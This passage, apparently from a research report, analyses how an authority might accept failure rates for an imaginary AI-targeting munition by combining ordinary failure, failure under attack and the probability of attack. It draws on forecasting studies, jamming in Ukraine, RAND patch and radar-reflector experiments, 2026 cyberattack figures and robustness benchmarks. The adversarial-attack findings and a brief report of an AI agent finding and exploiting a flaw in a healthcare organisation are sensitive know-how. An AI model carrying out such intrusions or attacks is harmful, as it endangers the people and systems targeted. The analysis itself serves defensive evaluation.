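The authority can work out what range of q its limits for the munition imply. On the merged figure, accepting C over A and B makes sense only if q is between 0.29% and 2.7%, so an authority that thinks q is about 0.1% has set limits that conflict with its own estimate. Publishing the implied range beside the limits would reveal such conflicts.

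*On the consistency of risk acceptance criteria with normative theories for decision-making* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2008) makes the complaint more formal by showing that acceptance limits can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. Under this axiom, if someone prefers one option to another, mixing both with the same third option in the same proportions should not reverse the preference.

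Suppose an authority permits at most 0.002 failures per planned strike and buys the cheapest munition that meets this limit. A cheap munition fails at a rate of 0.003 and an expensive one at 0.001, so the authority buys the expensive one. Now suppose headquarters will cancel half of all planned strikes at random. The rates per planned strike fall to 0.0015 and 0.0005, both munitions pass, and the authority buys the cheap one. The choice reverses even though the chance of cancellation is the same for both munitions. Stating the limit per strike carried out would prevent this particular reversal.

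Ekenberg, Boman and Linnerooth-Bayer (1997), in *Catastrophic Risk Evaluation*, defended limits against this kind of criticism. They argued that expected utility requires precise probabilities, which nobody has for rare catastrophes, so the usual calculation can mislead in those cases. They proposed removing the options that break a limit and comparing the rest by expected value. If an input is known only as a range, an option breaks the limit when some values in the range would break it. They admitted that limits alone are not enough, especially when every option breaks one and the decision-maker still has to choose. An authority that had only A and B would be in that position. Their argument supports using limits to supplement averages, but gives less support to dropping q, because their limits combine an outcome's severity with its probability.

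Another objection is that thresholds can reject the safer system. If q is 0.001, C can be expected to fail about 199 times in 100,000 engagements, 59 more than A. But if q is 0.01, A can be expected to fail 499 times, 221 more than C. An authority that considers only these two values should prefer A only if it is at least 79% sure that q is 0.001. This is a good reason to accept C, though it relies on a rough judgment about q, which the two-threshold rule was meant to avoid.

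The reply is weaker for near misses. A version of C with p = 0.0021 and w = 0.01 would fail the rule by 0.0001, even though it resists patches nine times better than C and has a lower merged figure whenever q exceeds about 0.25%.

A limit on w also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports the accuracy of one image classifier as the permitted change to the image grows:

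| Permitted change to the image | Accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.08% | 7.92% |
| 1/255 | 86.44% | 13.56% |
| 2/255 | 80.44% | 19.56% |
| 4/255 | 66.69% | 33.31% |
| 8/255 | 43.45% | 56.55% |

With w* at 35%, this classifier passes if the attacker is limited to 4/255 and fails if the limit is 8/255. A developer who is allowed to define the attacker can therefore pass almost any threshold by choosing a weak attacker. The merged figure also depends on w, so it has the same weakness, but an honest analyst who narrows the definition must also increase r, the allowance for attacks outside it. The two-threshold rule has no such allowance. The authority can limit the problem by fixing the definition before it sees any results, or by setting a separate w* for each strength of attack.

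A commander who hears that Design C passed both tests does not learn how many failures to expect. The thresholds alone give only the ceiling (1 − q)p* + qw*, which still depends on q. However, the commander may be able to estimate q better than the officials who approved the weapon years earlier. If the enemy in one area has lately used patches in about 5% of engagements, the commander can combine that rate with C's two claims and expect at most 6.3 failures per 1,000 engagements. A merged figure calculated at approval with q = 0.01 would be 0.0028, or 2.8 per 1,000, and the commander could not correct it without p and w.

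### Ranges and official values for q

An authority can keep the merged figure without relying on a single estimate of q if it reports R for a range of q values. The table of the three designs does this for q from 0.001 to 0.1. The table and the break-even values show how much each design's risk depends on the enemy. To choose a design, the authority must still weight the values of q or adopt a rule such as minimising the worst expected loss.

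Policy could also fix a single value of q for every developer, so that none could gain by choosing a low one. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) does something similar for water suppliers, which must by law assess the risk of deliberate attack. It publishes default annual likelihoods of attack, which suppliers may adjust to local conditions and multiply by vulnerability and consequence. EPA acknowledges that there is no comprehensive database of attacks on water systems.

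EPA's official likelihood values changed substantially between 2019 and 2024. In August 2019, EPA put the annual likelihood of a cyberattack at 0.3 for a water supplier's business systems and 0.1 for the systems that control its equipment. EPA's *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2021) raised both to 1.0, citing the growing number of reported attacks. The 2024 edition kept cyberattack at 1 but replaced most of the other single values with ranges covering a factor of ten. The range is 0.01 to 0.1 for sabotage and one in a million to one in 100,000 for armed assault, although nobody has reported an armed assault on a US water system. EPA suggests that analysts either pick a value from the range or repeat the calculation at both ends.

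Using the same value of q for every design makes assessments comparable, but revising that value can change how the designs rank. If a weapons authority set q at 0.001 and later raised it tenfold, as EPA did for control systems, Design C would overtake Design A although neither design had changed. Where the official value is 1, as it now is for cyberattacks on water suppliers, the merged figure equals w, so the authority is again judging the conditional claim by itself.

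## How well the chance of an attack has been estimated

A value for q can come from expert judgement or from counts of past attacks. Researchers have scored thousands of expert forecasts about wars, missile launches and other political events. Jamming is common enough in some wars to count directly, but reports of field attacks on machine-learning perception are rare.

### Forecasts of wars and missile launches

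Brown and Cox, arguing against attack probabilities, cited a 2005 study in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored the predictions of 284 political experts. Mandel and Barnes (2014) summarise the results in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*. The experts did better than undergraduates but far worse than statistical models. They were overconfident, and experience did not make them more accurate. The most accurate were the "foxes". *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* explains that foxes look at a problem from several angles, while "hedgehogs" keep to one speciality.

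Mandel and Barnes got much better results from professional analysts. They scored 1,514 forecasts that a Canadian government unit made between March 2005 and December 2011. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, identifies the unit as the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where Barnes used to work, and says it covered the Middle East and Africa. In one forecast, the analysts gave a probability of 1/10 that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Subject experts later recorded whether each forecast event had happened.

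The main measure was the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores zero. Someone who always forecast the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. The analysts scored 0.074, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%. Their forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for Tetlock's best forecasters. They were also underconfident, meaning that events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often.

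Mandel and Barnes left out about 20% of the numerical forecasts because the outcome was ambiguous, along with forecasts that used words such as "might" with no number. Adding back the ambiguous cases raised the score to 0.090, and adding back the vague ones as 50% forecasts raised it to 0.097, both still far better than 0.240. Their follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts and could score 2,013. It again found good accuracy and underconfidence, and no sign that easy questions were the main reason. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), few other intelligence services could produce such evidence because most do not track their accuracy.

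American forecasting tournaments also give grounds for optimism. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community paid five university teams to compete on hundreds of questions. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, whose authors include members of one team, mentions a question about the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea. Another, quoted in *Developing Decision-Making Expertise in Professional Sports Staff*, was whether North Korea would launch a multi-stage missile before 10 May 2014. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* covers two years of one tournament, with more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 events. The same people tended to do well throughout, and those who were trained in probability or worked in teams were more accurate.

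Forecasts of what the parties to a conflict would decide were less accurate. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes a test with eight conflicts in which experts predicted 32% of decisions correctly. Their accuracy rose to 46% when they systematically compared each conflict with similar past cases.

### Rare attacks and the limits of a good score

Like the question of whether an enemy will attack this weapon's classifier, these questions concern deliberate acts by people who may hide their plans, and the forecasters had incomplete information. But the Canadian analysts mostly dealt with events that were about as likely to happen as not. Always forecasting the overall frequency would have scored 0.240, which means that the events happened in about 40% or 60% of cases, because 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For the imaginary munition, Design A, the important values of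 q are around 1% or lower.

Errors at that level barely change the Brier score. If the true q is 0.01, an analyst who says 0.01 can expect a score of 0.00990, and one who says 0.001 can expect 0.00998. The second score is less than 1% worse, but the second analyst's merged figure for Design A is 0.0014 instead of 0.0050. An excellent Brier score is therefore no evidence that an analyst can tell a 1% chance of attack from a 0.1% chance.

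The Canadian scale had nothing between 0 and 1/10, so analysts could not have stated a probability of 1%. Mandel and Barnes also found that making the forecasts more extreme, which included changing every 1/10 to 0, corrected the underconfidence and improved the average accuracy of the whole set. For Design A, the same correction would change q from 0.1 to 0 and the merged figure from 0.041 to 0.001, removing the risk of attack from the calculation.

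The tournaments collected 150,000 forecasts, but these covered only 199 events, and all the forecasts about one event share a single outcome. If each event had had a 1% chance of happening, only about two would have happened, which is too few to show whether forecasters who said 1% should have said 0.5% or 2%.

Forecasting attacks on a classifier also differs in other ways from the forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored. An attack on a classifier may go unnoticed, unlike the start of a war. Forecasters also need to define what counts as an attack, because soldiers have always hidden vehicles under nets and paint. An authority that approves a munition may change the enemy's plans by doing so, whereas the Canadian analysts did not make policy. Their forecasts looked no more than about a year ahead, but a munition may stay in service for decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr)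 forecasts tend to be* points out that longer forecasts are hard to check because a properly designed test of ten-year forecasts takes at least ten years.

### Jamming in Ukraine

The chance of an attack is easier to estimate when attacks are routine. In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam drone radio links and satellite navigation, and broadcast false navigation signals. Near the front, a planner can expect interference and set q close to 1.

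When the chance of an attack, q, is close to 1, the merged figure R is close to the worst-case limit w, and a small error in q changes R by only a small proportion. Suppose a drone's navigation component has the same limits as Design A, 0.001 in ordinary use and 0.4 under jamming. Raising q from 0.9 to 1 raises R from 0.36 to 0.4, a change of about a tenth. Raising q by the same ten percentage points from 0.01 would raise R from 0.005 to 0.045.

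Crews usually notice when they lose a signal, so a force can count jamming incidents and update q from recent flights. False navigation signals are harder to count because the receiver still shows a position. The rate also varies by place, so a figure from the front in Ukraine would be far too high for a patrol in a quiet area.

w may change even where q stays near 1 for years. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, describe how the two sides in the Second World War kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar. The advantage went to the side that was quicker to notice when the enemy had defeated a device and replace it. For jamming, the authority therefore needs up-to-date tests of w more than a better forecast of q.

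### Patches in the field

There are few public reports of enemies using printed patterns against military recognition systems. One explanation, from Zhang and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, is that these attacks are hard to carry out and an enemy often has cheaper options.

Zhang and colleagues attached patches to a Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route while a drone filmed from heights of up to 400 feet. The patches targeted three detection models, and the researchers assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of each one. Detection fell almost to zero when they added the patterns to the images by computer. But the printed patches confused the models only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. The researchers estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work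 at realistic surveillance distances.

They also calculated that even a patch with a 99% success rate would let the system identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds of video. This figure fits a camera that takes 30 frames a second and a patch that has an independent 1% chance of failing in each frame. But successive frames are nearly identical, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next, and a correct identification may take much longer.

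Radar was easier to disturb, at least in simulation. The researchers added the reflection of a one-foot metal reflector to the centre of each vehicle in a set of radar images. The model's average precision, a measure of how well it located and identified vehicles, fell from 57% to 32%. After they retrained the model on images with reflectors, its average precision rose to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which could lead the other side to look more closely.

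Another experiment suggests that keeping a model's design secret offers limited protection. A simple image classifier classified 73% of normal images correctly. An attacker who knew everything about it reduced this to 8%, and one who had to guess its design and collect separate training data still reduced it to 18%. Zhang and colleagues counted the second attacker's extra work among the practical obstacles.

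The study is good evidence that patches will seldom hide vehicles from high-flying surveillance aircraft, but weaker evidence about Design A, where the danger is that a patch makes an ambulance look like a target. The researchers studied only attempts to hide an object and left deception for later work. A munition also flies towards its target, so its camera may get close enough to resolve a pattern that a surveillance drone would miss.

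An enemy may also use cyber weaknesses in the surrounding system to affect the AI component, as the National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) warns the US Air Force. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that many academic attacks on models may fail in real conditions, and that ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical for someone who already has access. An analyst who sets q low because patches are impractical still has to allow for these cyberattacks.

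### What an absence of reports can prove

Reports of attacks may be rare because attacks are rare, because nobody recognises them, or because the people who know about them keep quiet. If a pattern misleads Design A into striking an ambulance, the explosion may destroy the pattern, and investigators may blame poor light. The force that fired the weapon has reason not to reveal the weakness. Zhang and colleagues say that it is often trivial to update a model against a specific attack once someone has detected it, so the enemy also has reason to keep a working pattern secret. An enemy might therefore save the pattern for an important operation, and years without a report could then end with many attacks in one week.

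The rule of three, which earlier gave an upper limit on p from failure-free tests, shows how much this matters. Suppose a force has used a munition in n engagements without reporting an attack, and that d is the chance that it would recognise and report one. The upper limit on q, at 95% confidence, is then about

3 / (n × d)

After 3,000 engagements, the limit is 0.001 if the force would report every attack. If it would report only one in 20, the limit is 0.02, and Design A's merged figure rises from 0.0014 to 0.0090. The analyst must now guess d, the share of attacks reported, instead of guessing about the enemy, but investigators can at least improve that guess by examining more failures. They could also measure d by staging attacks in exercises and counting how many the crews report.

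A military force that records every failure in service, whatever its cause, can estimate the total risk without knowing q, the chance of an attack. But that estimate reflects only the enemies the force has already faced, and it comes too late to inform the decision to approve the weapon.

### The rise in cyberattacks in 2026

Recent figures on cyberattacks show how quickly an attack rate can change, but they cover attacks on the computers of companies and public bodies, not on weapons.

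Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report data breaches within three to five days of discovering them. *Double Trouble* (2026), by the staff of Nippon.com, and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the number of reports involving unauthorised access:

| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
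| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Under 200 a month | Under 7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 52 |

The daily rate in early October was five times September's and 15 times the previous year's average. This increase was hard to predict from earlier official figures. In July, the commission reported that data breaches of all kinds had fallen from 21,007 to 19,417 in a year, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Logs over 19,000 Personal Data Breaches in FY 2025* (2026).

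Nippon.com's staff write that many of the recent breaches are thought to involve AI tools. They add that one attack on a cloud provider can affect several companies, so the number of reports may have grown faster than the number of attacks. But Xinhua notes that the figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms. The reports also count only successful attacks, so they track something like q × w. The increase could mean that attackers tried more often, that a larger share of their attempts worked, or both.

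Britain's official public assessment of the cyber threat changed within weeks. On 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that such a rise might come in the following months, though experts had still not seen one (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, NCSC officials said they had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). These statements may not contradict each other, because AI-assisted attacks are only some of all attacks. But an analyst who relied on the public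 assessment in early November would have missed the rise in AI-assisted attacks that was already under way.

The NCSC officials gave no figures. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that the security industry disagrees about how serious the situation is, and that some firms cannot keep up with demand.

According to the officials, the attackers exploit known weaknesses, and good security practice would prevent nearly all the incidents. But attacks are now faster, more persistent and cheap. Johnson describes an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which the attacker simply asked an AI agent to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

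Lower costs can raise q even if the weapon and the enemy's aims stay the same. In the earlier model of deterrence, suppose new tools halve the enemy's maximum cost, from half the value of success to a quarter. For Design A, q rises from 1% to 1.25%, because the enemy now uses every opportunity. For Design B, which is harder to fool with patches, q doubles from 0.125% to 0.25%. Design B's risk is still lower, but an estimate of its q based on the difficulty of the attack is now wrong by a factor of two.

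### How long an estimate lasts

The best estimates of q are for jamming at an active front. Crews can count it every week, and moderate errors have little effect on R. The estimate holds until the enemy moves its jammers or the force moves. Organisations have useful counts of cyberattacks, but in the Japanese figures the rate rose fivefold from one month to the next. A weapons authority would also need counts from military systems, since a rate for companies cannot simply be applied to a munition.

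For patches against a munition like Design A, the evidence supports at most an upper limit on q, and that limit depends on how many attacks the force would recognise. The limit could stop holding as soon as an enemy found a pattern that worked. Zhang and colleagues expect the side under attack to need days or weeks to develop a countermeasure, plus weeks to train personnel. Before that, it has to notice the attack, and they say how long this takes depends partly on luck.

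An outdated estimate does no harm if the correct value would have led to the same decision. In the earlier comparison of three designs, Design C had the lowest merged figure for any q between 0.29% and 2.7%. If the authority chose Design C on an estimate of 1%, it would still be the right choice if attacks doubled, but Design B would be better if they increased fivefold.

The same test applies to a limit on total risk. Suppose the authority will accept no merged figure above 0.01, and estimates q at 1% for both Design A and Design C. Design A exceeds the limit once q passes about 2.3%, and Design C once q passes about 9.2%. The true value of q can therefore be about nine times the estimate before Design C exceeds the limit, but only about twice the estimate for Design A, because Design C's failure rate under attack is much lower.

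## What tests on machine-learning models show about a single score

An authority with a good estimate of q, the chance of an attack, still needs values for p, the failure rate without an attack, and w, the failure rate with one. These come from tests on the machine-learning model. Since 2020, researchers have tried several ways of combining such test results into one number. Each requires somebody to choose weights, and the number depends heavily on them.

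### Choosing the weights

The attempt closest to the merged figure came from Schwerdtner and colleagues, who worked at the company Neurocat and at Volkswagen. They defined a model's risk as

ρ = ∫∫ L(f(x + δ)) dPₓ(δ) dP(x)

Here x is an image, δ is a disturbance added to it, f(x + δ) is the model's answer, and L is the loss that this answer causes. The inner integral averages the loss over disturbances and the outer one averages it over images. If the disturbances fall into separate kinds, the risk is a weighted sum:

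ρ = Σ αᵢρᵢ

where ρᵢ is the risk from one kind and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. If the only kinds are "attack" and "no attack", this is the merged figure, and the weight on attacks is q.

One paper gave the example of a self-driving car in a city with regular fog and rain, and a 0.1% chance that someone had tampered with a street sign. The paper assumed the 0.1%, gave no method for estimating it, and left it out of its experiment, which compared 20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The experiment had four groups of tests: sensor faults (such as wrong brightness), random noise, artificial rain and fog, and three kinds of attack. The final score was a plain mean of the results. If the four groups count equally, attacks have a weight of 25%, which is 250 times the 0.1% in the example.

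Changing the weight given to attacks can reverse a ranking. Suppose one classifier fails 10% of the time without an attack and 80% with one, while a hardened classifier fails 15% and 40% of the time. The hardened classifier has the lower combined failure rate if attacks are weighted at 25% (21% against 28%), but the higher one if they are weighted at 0.1% (15% against 10%). Schwerdtner and colleagues stored every result separately, so a user could change the weights without repeating the tests.

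*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) also used equal weights, but combined properties that are harder to compare. It tested more than 500 models on three tasks: identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, classifying land use in satellite images, and finding cancer in tissue samples. Each model's overall score was the average of five scores, each from 0 to 1, for its accuracy on familiar data, its accuracy on changed data such as satellite images from later years, its resistance to attack, how well its stated confidence matched its accuracy, and its ability to flag inputs unlike anything in its training.

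Most pairs of properties were barely related. After Corso and colleagues accounted for differences between training methods, one property usually explained less than a fifth of the variation in another. The overall score therefore reveals little about any single property. A model can lose 0.4 on resistance to attack and keep the same overall score by gaining 0.1 on each of the other four properties.

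The attack score can also mislead by itself, because it is accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time normally and 54% under attack scores 0.9. A model that is right 95% of the time normally and 76% under attack scores 0.8, although it is better in both conditions. Corso and colleagues acknowledged that averaging loses detail, and they set no acceptance thresholds because the right ones depend on the use.

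*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 image classifiers and combined their accuracy, resistance to disturbances, training time and other results in one score. It rescaled each result so that the worst model in the comparison got 0 and the best got 1, so a model's score depends on which other models are included. Suppose Model X is right 95% of the time normally and 40% under attack, and Model Y is right 90% of the time normally and 50% under attack. With equal weights, both score 0.5. If someone adds Model Z, which is right 60% of the time normally and 45% under attack, Model Y rises to 0.93 and Model X stays at 0.5, although neither model has changed.

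*FRAME* (2025) computes a score for each possible attack from its feasibility, impact and success rate. Feasibility comes largely from a questionnaire about the system, so it reflects how easily someone could carry out the attack, not how often anyone will. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) lets the user specify the attacker's actions and repeat the assessment for attacks of different kinds and strengths. The results are conditional claims like w, so the user does not need to know q.

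### Weights from the operational profile

The operational profile, the assumed distribution of situations in use, is a better source of weights for p. Dong and colleagues built their reliability model on it, in four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells.
2. Estimate from data how likely each cell is to occur in use, written Opᵢ.
3. Test random inputs from each cell to find the share that the model misclassifies, written λᵢ.
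4. Add up the products: λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ.

The first test used an artificial task whose inputs were points on a square divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' failure rates was 0.30%. Weighting by the profile raised it to 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where inputs were most common.

The same model misclassified 1.8% of a separate set of test points, nearly four times the 0.49%. This may be because the method treats the model's own majority answer as correct in any cell with no data, so a cell where the model is consistently wrong counts as almost free of errors. Dong and colleagues accepted that this is a strong assumption if the model performs very badly in some regions. For a weapon, those regions could be the rare scenes with a bus or an ambulance.

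Photographs have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compressed each image into a few numbers, estimated the profile from those, and tested a random selection of cells. They applied this method to a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its own docking cage, and to a real wheeled robot that had to recognise five traffic signs. For both, they also trained a second version of the model on attacked images. This training made the underwater vehicle's model more reliable, but it cut a standard measure of the wheeled robot's detection accuracy from 0.98 to about 0.81 and may have made that model less reliable overall.

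Both results concern p. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely. That may be reasonable for camera noise, but not for an enemy who looks for the one input in the cell that causes an error.

Later research pays more attention to doubts about the profile. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. A user who asks nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would get 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would get 59%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) therefore gives a range for reliability instead of one value, and the range narrows as records of actual use accumulate.

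*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) treats false alarms and misses separately, and works out the least favourable conclusion consistent with what an assessor can justify. This matters for Design A, the imaginary munition, because a false alarm could mark an ambulance as a target, while a miss only means that a tank is not attacked.

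### Random disturbances and attackers

Much of this work rests on probabilistic robustness, the chance that a model still gives the right answer after a small random disturbance. For an image x with correct label y, it is

PR(x, γ) = E[I(f(x + δ) = y)]

The disturbance δ is random and no larger than γ, and I equals 1 if the model's answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The average, E, is therefore the share of disturbances that do no harm, and 1 − PR is the share that cause failure. Worst-case robustness requires the model to be right for *every* disturbance up to size γ, so a single harmful one is enough to fail.

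A model can do very well on one measure and very badly on the other. For example, two models might be tested on the same 100 images. With the "scattered" model, one disturbance in 10,000 causes an error on each image. With the "clustered" model, no disturbance causes an error on 90 of the images, but half of all disturbances cause an error on the other ten.

| Model | Failure rate under random disturbances | Failure rate in the worst case |
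|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.01% | 100% |
| Clustered | 5% | 10% |

Someone who tried 3,000 random disturbances on one of the scattered model's images would have a 74% chance of finding no error. An attacker who knows the model can use its mathematics to work out which changes push it towards a wrong answer, instead of searching at random.

Zhao describes methods for measuring very small failure shares, such as multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one-in-a-million share might become six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance. But even an exact figure does not show whether an attacker can find a disturbance that causes failure.

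Real models behave like this too. In *PRBench*, Zhang and colleagues trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in different ways. They tested it with random noise that changed each colour value by up to 3% of its range, and with AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks:

| Training | Correct without disturbance | Correct images that stay correct under noise | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
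| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | About 0% |
| With attacks | 83.8% | 99.6% | 46.3% |

Training with random noise produced a model that resisted noise but had almost no resistance to attack, while training with attacks improved resistance to both. A model's resistance to attack is therefore some evidence that it will resist random noise, but the reverse is not true.

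The middle column makes the model trained with attacks look better than it is, because it leaves out images that the model misread before noise was added. If those images stay wrong under noise, this model misreads about 16.5% of all images, and the model trained with noise misreads 6.7%. An analyst who needs a value for p should use these totals.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026), which of two models was better depended on the measure. One model had standard attack training, and the other was trained with a new method that gave less weight to the most extreme attacked images. The new model did slightly better under random noise (95.5% against 95.3%) and was right 0.44 percentage points more often on undisturbed images, but it did much worse under attack (32.5% against 45.8%). Based on the undisturbed and attacked results alone, the standard model is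 the better choice if the probability of attack is above about 3%.

### How w changes with the attack

The measured failure rate under attack depends on the attack that testers use. *PRBench* includes a model whose training concentrated on the most harmful random disturbances it met. Zhang and colleagues first attacked it with a method that alters the image in small steps, each chosen to increase the model's error. The model failed on 58% of images with ten steps and 67% with 20. A different attack made it fail on all of them. A tester who stopped after the ten-step attack would have reported a worst-case failure rate, w, of 0.58 when the true value was 1.

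Older attacks can be even more misleading. One of the three that Schwerdtner and colleagues used changes the image in a single step. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a model trained against that attack correctly classified 84.9% of undisturbed images but 0% under AutoAttack. A model trained with a better method failed 49% of the time under a 50-step attack and 58% of the time under AutoAttack.

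Researchers sometimes choose a weaker attack on purpose. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many properties, uses a milder attack than AutoAttack because AutoAttack pushed the accuracy of nearly all models without special training below 10%, which made it hard to tell them apart. That is sensible for research, but a figure from the milder attack would be far too low for w.

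Measurements also appear to stabilize once a model has faced strong attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out one of AutoAttack's methods and cut the number of steps from 100 to 40, but measured accuracy was only about half a percentage point higher than on the public leaderboard. For models like these, more computing time for the same attacks would probably change w very little. However, w is still high. The hardened CIFAR-10 models in *VanillaBench* correctly classify between 27% and 64% of attacked images, so even the best of them fails on more than a third.

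A new kind of attack can still have a large effect. Most tests limit the size of the disturbance, but researchers measure size in several ways, such as the largest change to any one pixel or the total change over the image. A model that withstands disturbances that are small by one measure may fail against those that are small by another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a "multi-norm worst-case gap" averaging 23.5 percentage points across ten leading models.

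The value of w also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In *RobustBlack* (2024), AutoAttack, which has full access to the model, defeated hardened models 26–28% of the time, while several attacks without that access succeeded only about 1% of the time, so w could be 0.28 or 0.01 for the same model. The model that was strongest against AutoAttack was weaker than other leading models against attackers without access, because it combined a hardened network with an ordinary one. An authority that compares designs on w therefore has to decide first whether the enemy is likely to have captured a copy of the munition.

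Nearly all these tests, including those by Corso and colleagues on satellite images, altered image files. RAND's experiment with a Jeep showed that a w based on altered files may be too high for an enemy who has to print and place a pattern. It may still be too low for an enemy who uses a method nobody tested.

### Proofs and attacks on the same models

Running a proof and an attack on the same model shows how far apart the upper and lower limits on w are. In their study of traffic signs, Saxena and colleagues did this for two networks, each with ordinary training and with training on partly masked images:

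| Network and training | Highest failure rate the proof allows | Failure rate under tested patches |
|---|---|---|
| Wide network, ordinary | 98.3% | 27.2% |
| Wide network, masked images | 46.5% | 19.1% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 95.2% | 25.4% |
| ResNet-50, masked images | 40.0% | 14.3% |

With ordinary training, the proof barely constrained w for the wide network, which could have been anywhere from 27% to 98%. Training on masked images lowered both limits and reduced the gap from 71 percentage points to 27. At q = 0.01, the attack part of the merged figure would fall from 0.0027–0.0098 to 0.0019–0.0047. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, by 0.6 points for one network and 2.4 for the other.

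The gap between the attack result and the proven limit can be much narrower. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) measures the error in images that networks compress and then rebuild. On CIFAR-10, with each colour value altered by at most 2/255 of its range, the stronger of two attacks raised the error from 0.0049 to 0.0054, and the proven upper limit was 0.0055. With changes of up to 8/255, the attack raised the error to 0.0124, and the limit was 0.0153. The gap therefore grew from about 2% of the attack result to 23%.

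A wide gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy does not show whether the attack was too weak or the proof too crude. Incomplete proof methods save time by using approximations, so they may fail to certify an image that is safe. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) uses accuracy under attack as an upper limit on what a complete method could certify. If an incomplete method has already certified close to that limit, a slower proof is not worth running.

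Robustness proofs, complete or incomplete, are hard to obtain for large models. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still used a seven-layer network, and on the most varied of its three image sets it allowed each pixel to change by only 1/255 of its range. A munition's recognition system would probably be larger, and a camouflage patch changes some pixels completely.

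### From test results to the merged figure

These experiments can supply p if the test images match the operational profile. They can also supply a range for w against the attacks that testers tried or proofs covered. They cannot supply q, because the testers decide how many images to attack, which is none in a random test (q = 0) and all of them in an attack test (q = 1).

Tests can, however, show how much the choice of model depends on q. In *PRBench*, the model trained with random noise was wrong on about 6.7% of all images under noise and on nearly all images under AutoAttack. The model trained with attacks was wrong on about 16.5% and 53.7%. Treating these as p and w, the break-even attack probability is

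0.098 / (0.098 + 0.463) ≈ 0.175

The model trained with attacks is the better choice only if the enemy attacks in more than about 17.5% of engagements. But its failure rate under attack, w, is at least 53.7% and could be higher. If a better attack defeated it 70% of the time, the break-even value would rise to about 25%. An authority that expected attacks in 20% of engagements would have chosen the wrong model, even though its estimate of the attack rate, q, was correct.

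## How weapons programmes have accepted failure rates and worst-case claims

Weapons authorities had to rule on conditional claims long before machine learning. In the 1960s, American officials had to decide how safe a nuclear bomb should be in a plane crash, and whether to include the chance of a crash in the calculation. People who guard nuclear sites, design military aircraft and test AI-enabled weapons have since faced versions of the same question, and have not all answered it the same way.

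### The Walske criteria

Early American nuclear bombs had a removable core of nuclear material, which crews kept apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use. A crash could set off the conventional explosives, but without the core there could be no nuclear explosion. In the late 1950s, designers began sealing the core inside, and safety came to depend on switches that kept electricity away from the detonators. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell out. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that the break-up and the fall damaged or activated three of one bomb's four safety mechanisms, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent a nuclear explosion.

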